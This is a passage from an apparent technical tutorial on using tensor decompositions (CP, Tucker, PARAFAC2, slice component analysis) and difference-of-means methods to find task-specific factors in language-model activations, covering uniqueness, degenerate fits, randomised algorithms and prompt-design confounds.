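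Kruskal's condition also misses many unique decompositions. In a 10 × 10 × 10 tensor, it can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 factors, while newer results reviewed by Borsoi and colleagues show that almost every choice of up to 34 factors gives a unique decomposition. Because a single pair of parallel vectors reduces a k-rank to 1, *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) replaces k-ranks with a condition on ordinary ranks, which can confirm uniqueness in some cases where Kruskal's condition fails.

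Kruskal's theorem covers only decompositions that reproduce the tensor exactly. Some tensors can also be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer factors. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) proved in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* that this can't happen when a tensor meets Kruskal's condition, or even when its k-ranks add up to only 2R + 1. The k-ranks in the toy example with proportional layers add up to 2R + 1, so its activations determine that there are two factors, but not which two.

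### Fitting the factors

Simultaneous diagonalisation works well on clean data, but most analysts fit CP models by alternating least squares. This algorithm relies on the model being linear in each mode when the other two are fixed.

1. Choose R and fill the prompt, hidden-unit and layer vectors with random numbers.
2. Hold the prompt and layer vectors fixed and find the hidden-unit vectors that minimise the sum of squared errors.
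3. Do the same for the prompt vectors and then for the layer vectors, each time with the other two modes fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling noticeably.

Each update is an ordinary linear regression. With ten factors and the activation tensor above, step 2 fits ten numbers for each hidden unit to that unit's 32,000 recorded values. No update can increase the error, but the algorithm can get stuck far from the best solution, at a point that no single update improves. When some factors are much larger than others, several components can also describe the same large factor. A variant that orthogonalises the vectors at each step avoids this, but its guarantees require the factors to be close to perpendicular, an assumption much like the one that made PCA unsuitable.

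Arvanitakis, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2025), in *Guarantees for Alternating Least Squares in Overparameterized Tensor Decomposition*, say that the conditions under which alternating least squares reaches the best fit are still poorly understood. They proved that a version that updates all three modes in parallel succeeds with high probability if it uses many more components than the tensor's rank, r. The number required grows as r², so ten true factors might require a hundred components or more. The resulting fit is good, but a decomposition with more terms than the rank is never unique, because one can take a shorter decomposition and split one of its terms in different proportions, such as two halves or a third and two thirds.

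Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz report that no one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decompose every tensor that meets Kruskal's condition. In practice, analysts run alternating least squares from many random starts and keep the solution with the lowest error. If most starts lead to the same factors, the algorithm has probably found the best fit, although the CP model could still be wrong for the data.

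### From a unique decomposition to a real factor

The uniqueness of CP is the usual reason for interpreting its factors. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) describes the decomposition as one that can reveal interpretable components in the data because it is unique. Applied to a network, the argument needs several premises:

1. The network's activations arise as a sum of factors of the CP form, plus noise.
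2. The analyst has fitted the right number of factors.
3. The noise is too small to move the factors far.
4. The algorithm has found the best fit.
5. The factors satisfy Kruskal's condition.

If all five are true, the fitted factors are close to the ones that produced the activations. An analyst can check only the fifth directly from the fitted vectors, and data with no meaningful factors can easily satisfy it. For example, the first eight digits of π can be arranged into two slices, (3 1; 4 1) and (5 9; 2 6). Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives (31 −22; 22 −16), which has eigenvalues of about 15.8 and −0.8. The digits therefore have an exact decomposition into two factors, with hidden-unit vectors of about (1, 0.69) and (1, 1.44). This decomposition is unique by Kruskal's theorem, even though no latent factors produced the digits.

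The example works because the array is tiny. Two factors can't reproduce a large array of random numbers, so a close fit to a large activation tensor with only a few factors is some evidence of structure. But the best approximation to random data can be unique even when it fits poorly. *Semialgebraic Geometry of Nonnegative Tensor Rank* (2016) cites a proof that almost every non-negative tensor has a unique best approximation by R non-negative factors. When an analyst checks Kruskal's condition on fitted vectors, the result applies to the approximation, not to the activations.

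The first premise, that the activations have CP form, is probably the most likely to fail in a network. A CP factor must have the same hidden-unit vector at every layer, but a network could represent translation along (1, 0) at layer 1 and along (0, 1) at layer 2. The CP model then needs two factors for one task. Both have the same prompt vector, so the k-rank for prompts is one, and the two factors are not unique. An apparent pair of translation factors could therefore be an arbitrary division of a single factor that changes between layers.

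**The number of factors.** Håstad showed that finding the rank of a tensor of rational numbers is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) extended this result to rank over the real and complex numbers. A tensor's rank can also depend on whether its factors must be real or may be complex. Suppose layer 2 rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that the slices are (1 0; 0 1) and (0 −1; 1 0). The eigenvalues of X₂X₁⁻¹ are then imaginary, and reproducing the slices exactly takes two complex factors or three real ones.

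For noisy activations, the number of factors that stand out from the noise is more useful than the exact rank. Almost every 10 × 10 × 10 tensor has a rank of at least 36, so a little noise raises the rank of a tensor built from five factors to 36 or more. Choosing the number of factors is a matter of judgement, and a wrong choice affects all of them. Adding an eleventh CP factor can change the other ten, whereas the first ten principal components stay the same when an eleventh is added.

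**Noise.** Kruskal's theorem has a form that is robust to noise, but how much error a decomposition tolerates depends on how different its factors are. In the toy example, two versions satisfied Kruskal's condition and differed only in their layer profiles, yet the same error moved the translation vector by 1.5 degrees in one and 45 degrees in the other. Borsoi and colleagues note that the stronger guarantees for noisy tensors require special constraints, such as nearly orthogonal factors.

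Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only about how the activations break down into parts, not about whether the network uses those parts to produce its answers.

### Factors that cancel each other

The fourth premise can fail for a reason unrelated to the algorithm, which is that a best fit might not exist. This never happens with matrices, where the first k terms of the SVD are always a best approximation of rank k. For tensors, de Silva and Lim (2008), in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, proved that it can happen in every size with at least two entries per mode. They give a simple example. Let x and y be two vectors that are not proportional, and write ⊗ for the outer product. The tensor

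A = x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x

has rank three. Now take the difference of two factors,

Aₙ = n(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n) − n x⊗x⊗x.

Multiplying out the brackets gives A plus terms that shrink as n grows. Two factors can therefore get arbitrarily close to A but never equal it, so a larger n can improve any two-factor fit.

Suppose x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). With n = 100, the two factors account for 99.99% of the sum of squares of A. Each is about 58 times as large as A, and their vectors are only 0.6 degrees apart in every mode. The factors have opposite signs and nearly cancel, leaving a small difference that approximates A. Someone who plotted them might report two strong, very similar components with opposite effects, although neither resembles anything in the data. Kruskal's condition does not detect this problem, since two vectors 0.6 degrees apart are still linearly independent and all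 three k-ranks are two.

De Silva and Lim also proved that the tensors without a best two-factor approximation fill a positive volume, so a random tensor has a positive probability of being one. No 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three, including the 90-degree turn above, has a best two-factor approximation. A small amount of noise can turn a tensor that has a best approximation into one that doesn't. De Silva and Lim advise against settling for a good approximation when no best one exists. Without a best solution, the result depends on when the computer stops, and the calculation is unstable.

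They also proved that whenever a sequence of R-factor fits converges to a tensor of higher rank, at least two of the factors grow without limit. An analyst can therefore spot the problem fairly easily by looking for pairs of factors that are much larger than the data and multiplying together the cosines of the angles between their vectors in the three modes. A product close to −1 means the two factors nearly cancel. If the product moves closer to −1 as the algorithm runs, the fit is probably degenerate.

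Non-negative factors rule out this kind of cancellation, because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as each of them. *Nonnegative approximations of nonnegative tensors* (2009) proved that a non-negative tensor always has a best approximation by any given number of non-negative factors, and *Nonnegative Canonical Tensor Decomposition with Linear Constraints* (2019) adds that this approximation is almost always unique. Non-negative factors suit activations that can't be negative, such as those after a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, but the residual stream has values of both signs. Requiring non-negative loadings on prompts and layers while allowing either sign on hidden units makes the loadings easier to read, but it doesn't rule out cancellation. In the example above, every vector is already non-negative, and the minus sign can go entirely into a hidden-unit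 vector.

Requiring the vectors in one mode to be perpendicular guarantees that a best fit exists, because the factors' sums of squares then add up to the fit's total and none can grow without limit. Prompts are often the best mode for this. If each factor is active on a separate group of prompts, the prompt vectors are already perpendicular, and the hidden-unit vectors can still be at any angle to each other. If the tasks share prompts, as in the toy example, the constraint will distort the factors. A penalty on large loadings also guarantees a best fit, but it shrinks the real factors along with the degenerate ones. Tarasov and colleagues mention sparsity as another common constraint. The simplest option is to fit fewer factors, since a best approximation by a single factor always exists.

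### Choosing the number of factors

The error of the best fit can't increase as R grows, so the error alone isn't enough to choose R. Bro and Kiers proposed a widely used diagnostic, core consistency, in 2003. It tests whether the fitted factors act separately. In a CP model, the prompt vector of factor 1 combines only with the hidden-unit and layer vectors of factor 1. Core consistency keeps the fitted vectors but allows every combination, such as the prompt vector of factor 1 with the hidden-unit vector of factor 2, and fits a weight to each by least squares. This amounts to fitting a Tucker decomposition, a more flexible tensor model, with the CP vectors held fixed.

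Call the weights g(p, q, r). If the CP model is right, they should be close to 1 when p, q and r are all equal and close to 0 otherwise. With t(p, q, r) for these ideal values,

core consistency = 100 × (1 − Σ(g − t)²/R).

A value near 100 means that the extra combinations add almost nothing. According to *The core consistency of a compressed tensor* (2018), a value near or below zero suggests that the CP model is inappropriate. The same paper describes the usual procedure, which is to compute the diagnostic for a range of R and choose the largest R with a reasonably high value. With one factor there is nothing to mix, so the value is always 100, as *Automatic Unsupervised Tensor Mining with Quality Assessment* (2015) points out.

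The diagnostic detects the cancelling factors, which Kruskal's condition did not. When Aₙ is used to approximate A, the two weights that should be 1 are 0 and 3, and three of the weights that should be 0 are 1 or −1. The squared differences sum to 8, which gives a core consistency of about −300, even though the factors fit 99.99% of the data.

A low value is harder to act on. *tHoops* (2017), which applies CP to basketball data, notes that it can mean either that R is wrong or that the data have no CP structure for any R. If a network's directions change from layer to layer, trying other values of R may never help. *tHoops* also warns that the size of the smallest mode can limit how useful the diagnostic is for choosing R. In an activation tensor, the smallest mode is usually the layers.

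Core consistency has no firm threshold. *Automatic Unsupervised Tensor Mining with Quality Assessment* considers it reasonable to expect values above 50 for some chemical data, but those data have an almost perfect CP structure, which there is little reason to expect from a language model. *Probabilistic PARAFAC2* (2018) cites advice to use core consistency only together with other checks, such as the residuals and the loadings. A high value also doesn't show that the factors mean anything. For example, the two factors in the digits of π have a core consistency of 100 because they fit exactly.

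## Other tensor models, the choice of modes and randomised computation

Core consistency keeps the vectors of a CP fit and gives a weight to every combination of them. The Tucker decomposition fits the vectors and the weights together:

T(i, j, k) ≈ Σ g(p, q, r) a_p(i) b_q(j) c_r(k),

where the sum runs over every combination of p, q and r. The weights g form a small core tensor, and the vectors for each mode form a factor matrix. CP is the special case in which g is zero unless p, q and r are equal. The number of vectors can differ between modes. With 20 prompt vectors, 20 hidden-unit vectors and 10 layer vectors, a Tucker model of the tensor of 1,000 prompts, 4,096 hidden units and 32 layers has about 106,000 numbers instead of 131 million.

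The extra weights bring back the rotation problem, because a change to the core can cancel any invertible mixing of the vectors in a mode. In the toy network with the copying direction (1, 0) and the translation direction (1, 1), a Tucker model with two vectors per mode fits exactly for any two independent hidden-unit vectors. The activations determine a subspace for each mode but not the directions within it, which is why Pearce and Martinsson consider Tucker factors less interpretable than CP factors. Tucker is good for finding how many dimensions each mode needs or for compressing a tensor, but it can't show which direction belongs to translation.

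The standard way to compute a Tucker decomposition is the higher-order SVD (HOSVD):

1. Unfold the tensor along one mode, which means rearranging it as a matrix with one row per entry of that mode. For hidden units, the matrix has 4,096 rows and 32,000 columns, one for each pair of prompt and layer.
2. Take the SVD of this matrix and keep the leading left singular vectors as the factor matrix.
3. Do the same for the other modes.
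4. Project the tensor onto the kept vectors in all modes to get the core.

On the toy activations, step 2 gives the same two perpendicular directions as PCA did, and neither is the copying or the translation direction.

Minster, Saibaba and Kilmer (2019) review the error of this method in *Randomized Algorithms for Low-rank Tensor Decompositions in the Tucker Format*. The squared error is at most the sum, over all modes, of the squared singular values that step 2 discards. The HOSVD is not generally the best Tucker approximation, but for a three-way tensor its error is at most √3 (about 1.73) times the smallest possible error. Higher-order orthogonal iteration starts from the HOSVD and refits one factor matrix at a time. It is usually more accurate but can stop at a local optimum.

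### Directions that change between layers

A CP factor has one hidden-unit vector for all layers, and a network may not keep a task in one direction. Slice tensor component analysis, which comes from neuroscience, drops this requirement. Each of its components is the outer product of one vector and one unrestricted matrix, called a slice. There are three classes of component, depending on which mode has the vector:

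- A hidden-unit component has a fixed direction, and its strength varies freely over prompts and layers.
- A prompt component has fixed loadings on prompts, and its direction can change at every layer.
- A layer component has a fixed profile over depth, and its direction can change with every prompt.

A CP factor has to meet all three descriptions at once. Suppose a network represents translation along a new, linearly independent direction at each of its 32 layers, with the same strengths across prompts at every layer. One prompt component describes this exactly, but CP needs 32 factors because the slice of hidden units by layers has rank 32. These factors are not unique, as in the two-layer case earlier.

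This flexibility requires more parameters. For the activation tensor above, a CP factor has 5,128 parameters, a hidden-unit component has 36,096, a prompt component has 132,072 and a layer component has about 4.1 million. A component with millions of parameters can easily fit noise, so the number of components in each class should depend on how well the model predicts entries left out of the fit.

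The components are also less well determined. Within one class, the model is a factorisation of one unfolding, so it has the rotation problem. The split between classes is ambiguous too. If a hidden-unit component has direction b and a prompt component has loadings a, adding a⊗b⊗z to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the total unchanged for any layer profile z. Extra criteria can select one solution, but the components then depend partly on those criteria.

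PARAFAC2 is a compromise between CP and this freedom. At layer k, it has the form

Xₖ ≈ BₖDₖAᵀ,

which differs from CP only in that the hidden-unit vectors Bₖ can change between layers. To limit the change, PARAFAC2 requires BₖᵀBₖ to be the same at every layer. The directions can turn, but the angles between them have to stay fixed. A network that moved translation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would therefore fit if its copying direction turned by the same angle. It would not fit if the two directions were 60 degrees apart at one layer and 90 degrees apart at the next. In return for this restriction, the factors are generally unique when there are enough layers and the factors' strengths vary enough between them.

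Because each Bₖ can have its own number of rows, PARAFAC2 also handles modes of unequal length, such as prompts with different numbers of tokens. Each prompt then has its own token loadings, while all prompts share the hidden-unit vectors. The fixed-angle condition applies to the token loadings, so any two factors must overlap to the same degree in every prompt. This is hard to justify for ordinary text, because one prompt might involve translation and copying at the same word and another at different words.

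### Which modes are legitimate

Tarasov and colleagues count activation streams among the objects in a language model that are naturally higher-order. But any tables of equal size can be stacked into a tensor, whether or not their entries correspond. CP, Tucker and slice tensor component analysis all assume that an index refers to the same thing throughout the tensor, and each of the three obvious arrangements makes a different assumption of this kind.

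| Array | What has to correspond | Where it does | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt × token × hidden unit | Token positions across prompts | Fixed templates | Ordinary text |
| Prompt × layer × hidden unit | Hidden units across layers | Residual stream | Units inside the MLPs |
| Task × item × hidden unit | Items across tasks | The same words in every task | Tasks with unrelated inputs |

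**Prompt × token × hidden unit.** The fifth token might be a verb in one prompt and half of a surname in another. A factor that loads on position five then combines activations that have only their position in common. Counting back from the last token helps a little, because it at least aligns the position from which the model predicts its answer. A fixed template such as "The French for ___ is" works better if every inserted word has the same number of tokens. Another option is to average the activations over all tokens with the same role, such as those of the inserted word.

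In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so all prompts that use the same template have identical activations before the blank. If each task has its own template, a factor that loads on those positions will separate the tasks perfectly, but only because the researcher wrote different words there.

**Prompt × layer × hidden unit.** Hidden unit 7 in layer 3's MLP has no special connection to hidden unit 7 in layer 20's. Renumbering the units of either MLP, along with their weights, would leave the network's function unchanged but would generally change a CP decomposition of the stacked activations, so the decomposition depends partly on an arbitrary numbering. The residual stream doesn't have this problem, because each layer adds its output to the same vector. Coordinate 7 at layer 20 is coordinate 7 at layer 3 plus whatever the layers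 in between have added, so renumbering the coordinates at one layer alone would change what the network computes.

This still guarantees only a common set of axes. A later block may use a direction for something else, and the running sum still makes layer profiles similar. If layer 3 adds one pattern, layer 5 adds another and no later layer changes either, the two patterns' profiles over 32 layers are only 15 degrees apart. A simple remedy is to record what each layer adds, x(ℓ) − x(ℓ−1), instead of the sum. Each pattern then appears at a single layer, so the two profiles are perpendicular. In a CP model, the subtraction changes only the layer vectors, so the prompt and hidden-unit vectors keep their meaning. The subtraction doesn't help separate two patterns that the same layer adds.

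If activation vectors are much longer in late layers than in early ones, the late layers dominate a least-squares fit. Dividing each layer by its own constant corrects this and preserves the CP form, because the constants can be moved into the layer loadings. Dividing every activation by its own length generally does not preserve the form, and may turn a tensor with a few factors into one with many. This is because the length depends on the prompt and the layer jointly, so it can't be moved into either set of loadings.

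**Task × item × hidden unit.** The researcher uses the same items in every task, for example by asking a model to translate, copy and spell backwards each of 100 words, and records the activations at the last token in one layer. The items therefore match across tasks, and a factor's task loadings show directly whether it is active on one task or several. This is probably the best arrangement for finding task-specific factors, although it excludes tasks that can't use the same items.

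This approach has a serious weakness when each task adds a fixed vector to the activation, whatever the word. The item vectors are then proportional, so the CP decomposition is not unique. The tensor determines the average activation for each task, but not how to divide those averages into factors. A researcher could compute the averages without tensor decomposition. CP adds something only when the factors vary in strength from word to word in different ways.

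CP may also need many factors to represent the answers. The last token's activation may contain the French for "dog", which depends on both the task and the word. If each of the 100 French words has its own direction, CP needs up to 100 factors, all with the same task vector. Slice tensor component analysis needs one component, with a vector over tasks and a slice over words and hidden units. Adding layers as a fourth mode may also help to separate factors that vary differently across layers.

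### Randomised Tucker decomposition

A randomised HOSVD replaces the SVD of each unfolding with a randomised SVD. It is cheapest when the algorithm shrinks the tensor after each mode, a variant called sequential truncation. To keep 20 directions in each mode of the activation tensor, with ten spare columns:

1. Unfold the tensor along the hidden units and find the best 20 directions with a randomised SVD, using a random matrix with 30 columns.
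2. Replace every activation with its 20 coordinates along these directions. The tensor shrinks from 131 million entries to 640,000.
3. Repeat the procedure for prompts and then for layers, each time on the reduced tensor. The core is what remains at the end.

The hidden-unit mode takes about 8 × 10⁹ multiply-adds, and the other two together take fewer than 10⁸. An exact SVD of the first unfolding would take about 5 × 10¹¹, or 68 times as many.

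The order of the modes affects how many computing resources the algorithm needs. Pearce and Martinsson suggest starting with the largest mode. If the algorithm began with the layers, the random matrix would need 4,096,000 rows and 30 columns, and would hold almost as many numbers as the activations themselves. Pearce and Martinsson also describe newer methods that avoid such large random matrices by combining smaller ones or by sketching along the short side of the unfolding. The order can also change the error, although Minster and colleagues show that the upper bound on the error of the exact version of the algorithm is the same for every order.

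For a target rank of k in each of d modes, Pearce and Martinsson bound the expected error at about √(d(k + 1)) times the best possible error. With three modes and a rank of 20, this multiple is 7.9. Applying the bound of Halko and colleagues to each mode, with ten spare columns, lowers the multiple to 3.1. As with matrices, these are worst-case figures, and power iteration should reduce the error.

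### Sketched least squares for CP

Alternating least squares spends nearly all its time on large regressions. To update the hidden-unit vectors of ten factors, it regresses each unit's 32,000 values on a matrix Z with 32,000 rows and ten columns. Each row of Z corresponds to one prompt-layer pair and contains, for each factor, the product of the prompt's loading and the layer's loading. Estimating ten coefficients requires far fewer observations, so the algorithm can use a sample of the rows.

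Battaglino, Ballard and Kolda (2017), in *A Practical Randomized CP Tensor Decomposition*, introduced a method of this kind called CPRAND. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw pairs of prompt and layer at random, with equal probabilities.
2. Compute only the corresponding rows of Z and read only the corresponding activations.
3. Solve the small regression for the new hidden-unit vectors.

The updates for prompts and layers work the same way. Battaglino and colleagues found that 10R log R samples were enough in all their experiments, provided that no small group of rows of Z mattered much more than the rest. For ten factors, that is about 230 samples. Updating all three modes once then takes about 1.2 × 10⁷ multiply-adds, compared with 3.9 × 10⁹ for the full regressions. In their timings with five factors, single iterations were up to 50 times faster on three-way tensors and more than 500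 times faster on five-way ones. The overall gain is somewhat smaller because sampled updates typically need more iterations. The error also no longer falls at every step, so the algorithm stops after several iterations without improving on its best fit.

Uniform sampling can miss the task-specific factors that this kind of study looks for. Suppose only five of the 1,000 prompts ask for a translation, and one factor is active only on those five. A sample of 230 pairs will miss all five prompts 32% of the time. The sampled column of Z for that factor is then all zeros, so the regression cannot determine the factor's hidden-unit vector.

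The leverage score of a row measures this danger. It is the squared length of the corresponding row in a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace as the columns of Z. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of factors. If a row has a score of 1, no other row can substitute for it. Battaglino and colleagues proved that the largest score in Z is at most the product of the largest scores in the two matrices that form it, so combining modes tends to even out the rows. But if one prompt vector and one layer vector are each concentrated on a single entry, combining them doesn't even out the rows.

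Their second algorithm, CPRAND-MIX, deals with this by mixing the data before sampling. It flips signs at random and applies a fast Fourier transform along each mode, which spreads every prompt across all the rows. The transform preserves lengths and angles, so the full regression keeps the same solution. For the activation tensor, mixing takes about as much computation as one full round of exact updates, and the algorithm does it only once. Battaglino and colleagues conjectured that the mixing had the distance-preserving property on which standard sketching guarantees depend. Larsen and Kolda (2020) report in *Practical Leverage-Based Sampling for Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition* that later work proved this.

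Larsen and Kolda instead sample important rows more often. Computing the exact leverage scores of Z would take as much computation as solving the regression, so they use an upper bound, the product of the prompt's leverage score and the layer's, each computed from its own factor matrix. The algorithm can sample rows in proportion to this bound by drawing a prompt and a layer independently. It also includes the most important rows every time. In the example with five translation prompts, those prompts would have high scores and would appear in almost every sample.

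For each regression, a theorem guarantees a squared error within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. Ignoring a constant, this takes about r²/ε samples for r factors in a three-way tensor, or around 1,000 for ten factors and a tolerance of 10%. But the constant is so large that guaranteeing this tolerance with 90% probability takes about 770,000 samples, while the regression for hidden units has only 32,000 rows. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a long series of nearly optimal regressions leads to the best CP fit, which isn't certain even with exact regressions.

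The practical results are better than the guarantee. Larsen and Kolda reduced the computing time from about four days to six hours on a tensor of Reddit data with 4.7 billion non-zero entries. Their method is designed for sparse tensors like this one, in which nearly all entries are zero, whereas activations are usually dense. They report that leverage sampling is viable for dense tensors too, but mixing is also possible there. On sparse tensors, mixing would fill in the zeros.

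Newer methods need fewer samples. *More Efficient Sampling for Tensor Decomposition With Worst-Case Guarantees* (2021) estimates the leverage scores more accurately, which avoids exponential growth in the sample size as modes are added. Pearce and Martinsson say that its method performs much like Larsen and Kolda's in practice. *Fast Exact Leverage Score Sampling from Khatri-Rao Products* (2023) samples from the exact scores without forming Z. *Accelerating the Canonical Polyadic Alternating Least Squares Optimization* (2026) selects rows with a randomised interpolative decomposition, which approximates a matrix using a subset of its rows or columns.

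With 1,000 prompts and one token from each, none of this is really necessary, because a graphics processor can do billions of operations in well under a second. Sampling becomes useful when the tensor includes every token and holds 26 billion numbers, or when it doesn't fit in memory.

### Compressing first, and what it loses

Tucker and CP also work well together. The algorithm first compresses the tensor with Tucker, then fits CP to the core and multiplies the resulting vectors by the Tucker factor matrices to return to prompts, layers and hidden units. Rotating the Tucker vectors does not change the result, because the corresponding rotation of the core cancels out in the last step. If the tensor is an exact sum of ten CP factors, the compressed subspaces contain all the factors' vectors, and the core keeps the information needed to recover them.

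A core with 20 entries per mode has 8,000 numbers, about 16,000 times fewer than the activation tensor. Each round of alternating least squares takes correspondingly less computation, so an analyst can try hundreds of random starts and many choices of R. Ma and Solomonik (2021) used a sketched Tucker decomposition this way in *Fast and accurate randomized algorithms for low-rank tensor decompositions* and found that CP converged faster and gave more accurate decompositions.

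Tucker compression can discard the factors a task depends on, because it keeps the directions with the most variance in each mode and a task may account for very little of the variance. A factor that is active on ten of 1,000 prompts has a hundredth of the sum of squares of an equally strong factor that is active on all of them. Suppose a tensor contains 20 of these common factors and one rare one, all perpendicular to each other in every mode. Compression to 20 directions per mode keeps 99.95% of the sum of squares but removes the rare factor. No CP algorithm can then recover it from the core, however many random starts it uses, because the core is the same as it would be without that factor.

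Projection multiplies a factor's size by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the kept subspace, once for each mode, so partial losses compound. If all three angles are 60 degrees, an eighth of the factor's size remains, or 1/64 of its sum of squares. The projected vectors also point in different directions from the originals, since they must lie within the kept subspaces. A factor disappears if its vector in just one mode is orthogonal to the kept subspace, even if its other two vectors are preserved perfectly.

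The error bounds limit only the total loss, so a tolerance of 1% of the sum of squares permits the loss of any factor that accounts for less than 1%. Small components can matter to a network, as the compression of the vision transformer's weights showed, and it would be unwise to assume that discarding them from activations is safer.

The simplest precaution is to keep many more directions than factors, perhaps 200 for the hidden units, which adds little computation when the other modes are small. Using equal numbers of prompts for each task also helps, since a factor active on half the prompts has 50 times the sum of squares of one active on 1% of them. If the tasks have very different amounts of variance, an analyst can find a subspace for each task and combine the subspaces before compressing.

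One check that takes little compute is to project the difference between two tasks' average activations onto the kept hidden-unit subspace and compare its length before and after. If only half the length remains, the compression has removed three quarters of the squared difference between the averages. The check can miss patterns that vary within a task and average to zero, so a good result doesn't prove that the compression is harmless.

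## What makes a factor specific to a task

A decomposition returns factors without names. When a researcher calls one of them a translation factor, the name can imply any of four claims:

1. The factor is active mainly on translation prompts.
2. An observer can decode the task from the factor's loadings.
3. The network needs the factor to translate well.
4. Other tasks do not need it.

The definition used so far requires the first, third and fourth. The second is easy to mistake for the third but much easier to test.

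Suppose a study has 500 translation prompts and 500 copying prompts, and a factor is active only on 25 translation prompts that contain an idiom. The first claim holds, because all of the factor's activity is on translation. But the best guess of the task from its loadings is right on only 525 of the 1,000 prompts, barely better than chance.

If every translation prompt starts with the word "Translate", a factor that responds to that word has loadings that identify the task every time. But if no later layer uses the factor's direction, removing it doesn't change the model's output. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) measures this gap between the information present and the information used at the last layer, by comparing what a linear classifier can extract from the final activation with what the model's output matrix expresses.

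A third factor might carry the identity of the word to be processed, with loadings five times as large on translation as on copying. An observer can decode the task from this factor, but removing it makes both translation and copying fail, because both tasks need the word's identity.

The fourth claim depends on which other tasks the researcher tries. A factor that copying doesn't need may still be essential for summarising a text in French. A later claim can also hold when an earlier one fails. For example, if the network adds the same vector to every activation, translation may depend on that vector even though its loadings are equal on all prompts and can't be used to identify the task.

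The methods below analyse recorded activations without interventions such as ablation or activation patching, so on their own they can support only the first two claims.

### Difference of means

The simplest method that uses task labels subtracts one average activation from another:

d = μ(translation) − μ(copying).

The projection dᵀx then scores any new activation x. For paired prompts, another method takes the difference within each pair, subtracts the mean of these differences and uses their first principal component as the direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) cites a finding that the difference of means often recovers directions better. One likely reason is that if a task contributes the same vector to every difference, subtracting the mean removes that vector, unless the researcher first reverses the order within some of the pairs.

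Both methods attribute every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts to the task. Consider one hidden unit in a design that crosses two tasks with two topics:

| Mean activation | Sport | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Copying | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The task difference is 6 − 2 = 4, and the topic difference is 5 − 3 = 2. If the researcher has only translation prompts about cooking and copying prompts about sport, the observed means are 7 and 1. The apparent task difference is then 6, because it includes the topic difference. With the opposite pairing, the means would be 5 and 3, and the apparent task difference would be 2. Adding more prompts with the same pairing would make either estimate more precise but would not correct it.

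Partial imbalance causes a proportional error. If 90% of the translation prompts but only 10% of the copying prompts are about cooking, the difference is 5.6. Weighting the four cells equally, regardless of how many prompts each contains, brings it back to 4. Three cells are enough if the task has the same effect on both topics, since 5 − 1 also gives 4, but testing that assumption requires the fourth.

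The assumption that task and item effects simply add together often fails. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether a language model's log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task. The interaction between fact and task was significant at every training checkpoint. When the analysis used raw probabilities instead, the interaction accounted for 41% of the variance in the final model. These results concern outputs rather than activations, but they make it seem less likely that a single task vector works equally well for every item.

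### Format, length and vocabulary

Across all hidden units, the topic difference is a vector that changes both the direction and the length of d. If the topic vector is perpendicular to the task vector and half as long, complete confounding turns d by 27 degrees.

Prompt sets for different tasks usually differ in several such ways at once. Translation prompts have extra French words, are longer, and may also have a label such as "French:" before the answer. If four nuisance differences were each half as long as the task vector, and perpendicular to it and to each other, their sum would be as long as the task vector. The estimated direction would then be 45 degrees off, but it would still separate the two prompt sets perfectly.

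*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed mean differences for six concepts and found that they all pointed in much the same direction. The paper interprets this as a shared signal that someone had modified the prompt, so the mean differences mostly reflected how the researchers made the prompts. Classifiers trained on the same six concepts had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B-A22B. This is weak evidence that the six concepts are separate, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

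The best remedy is to cross the task with each nuisance variable when writing the prompts, so that every task uses the same words, templates and range of lengths. Adding a second task can help when a property seems inseparable from the first. For example, a researcher can separate translation into French from French output by adding prompts that ask the model to copy French text, then comparing the two tasks, which both produce French.

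In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) build a crossed set from pairs of prompts. Some pairs share a goal but differ in framing, and others share a framing but differ in goal. Their theory requires every goal and every framing to appear in at least one pair of the relevant kind, which is a weaker condition than a full grid. They also point out that a full grid may be impossible because some goals and framings don't combine into a coherent prompt.

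Averaging activations reduces the influence of specific words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) averages activations from different tokens of a model's written reasoning, so that the content of individual tokens partly cancels. This works only for words that vary within a task, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of a word that appears in all of the task's prompts.

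### Common and specific parts

With more than two tasks, the same idea becomes a common-specific decomposition. It writes the mean activation of each condition c as

μ(c) ≈ a + Uz(c),

where a is a vector that all conditions share, the columns of U are a few perpendicular directions, and z(c) holds the coordinates of condition c. With two conditions, U has one column, which points along the difference of means. With eleven, it has at most ten.

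*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called MEAN-SVD, which subtracts the average of the condition means, takes an SVD and keeps the leading directions. It then replaces the average with a shared vector perpendicular to all the specific directions, so that removing the specific part leaves the shared part unchanged.

Their second method, DIFFPCA, needs the same items in every condition, as in the task × item × hidden unit arrangement. It subtracts each item's average over conditions, scales each remainder to length one and applies PCA to all the remainders together. Because it doesn't average the items into one mean per condition, DIFFPCA can return more than ten directions for eleven conditions. The extra directions may describe how a condition affects particular items, but they may also describe differences in wording.

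The common part can also be estimated from separate text. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) computes one mean activation per emotion from nine stories. It then takes the top principal components of the activations from 40 neutral stories, enough to explain half of their variance, and subtracts each emotion vector's projection onto them. This also removes any emotion signal that lies along those components, so the result depends on the choice of neutral text and the 50% threshold.

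### Contrastive PCA

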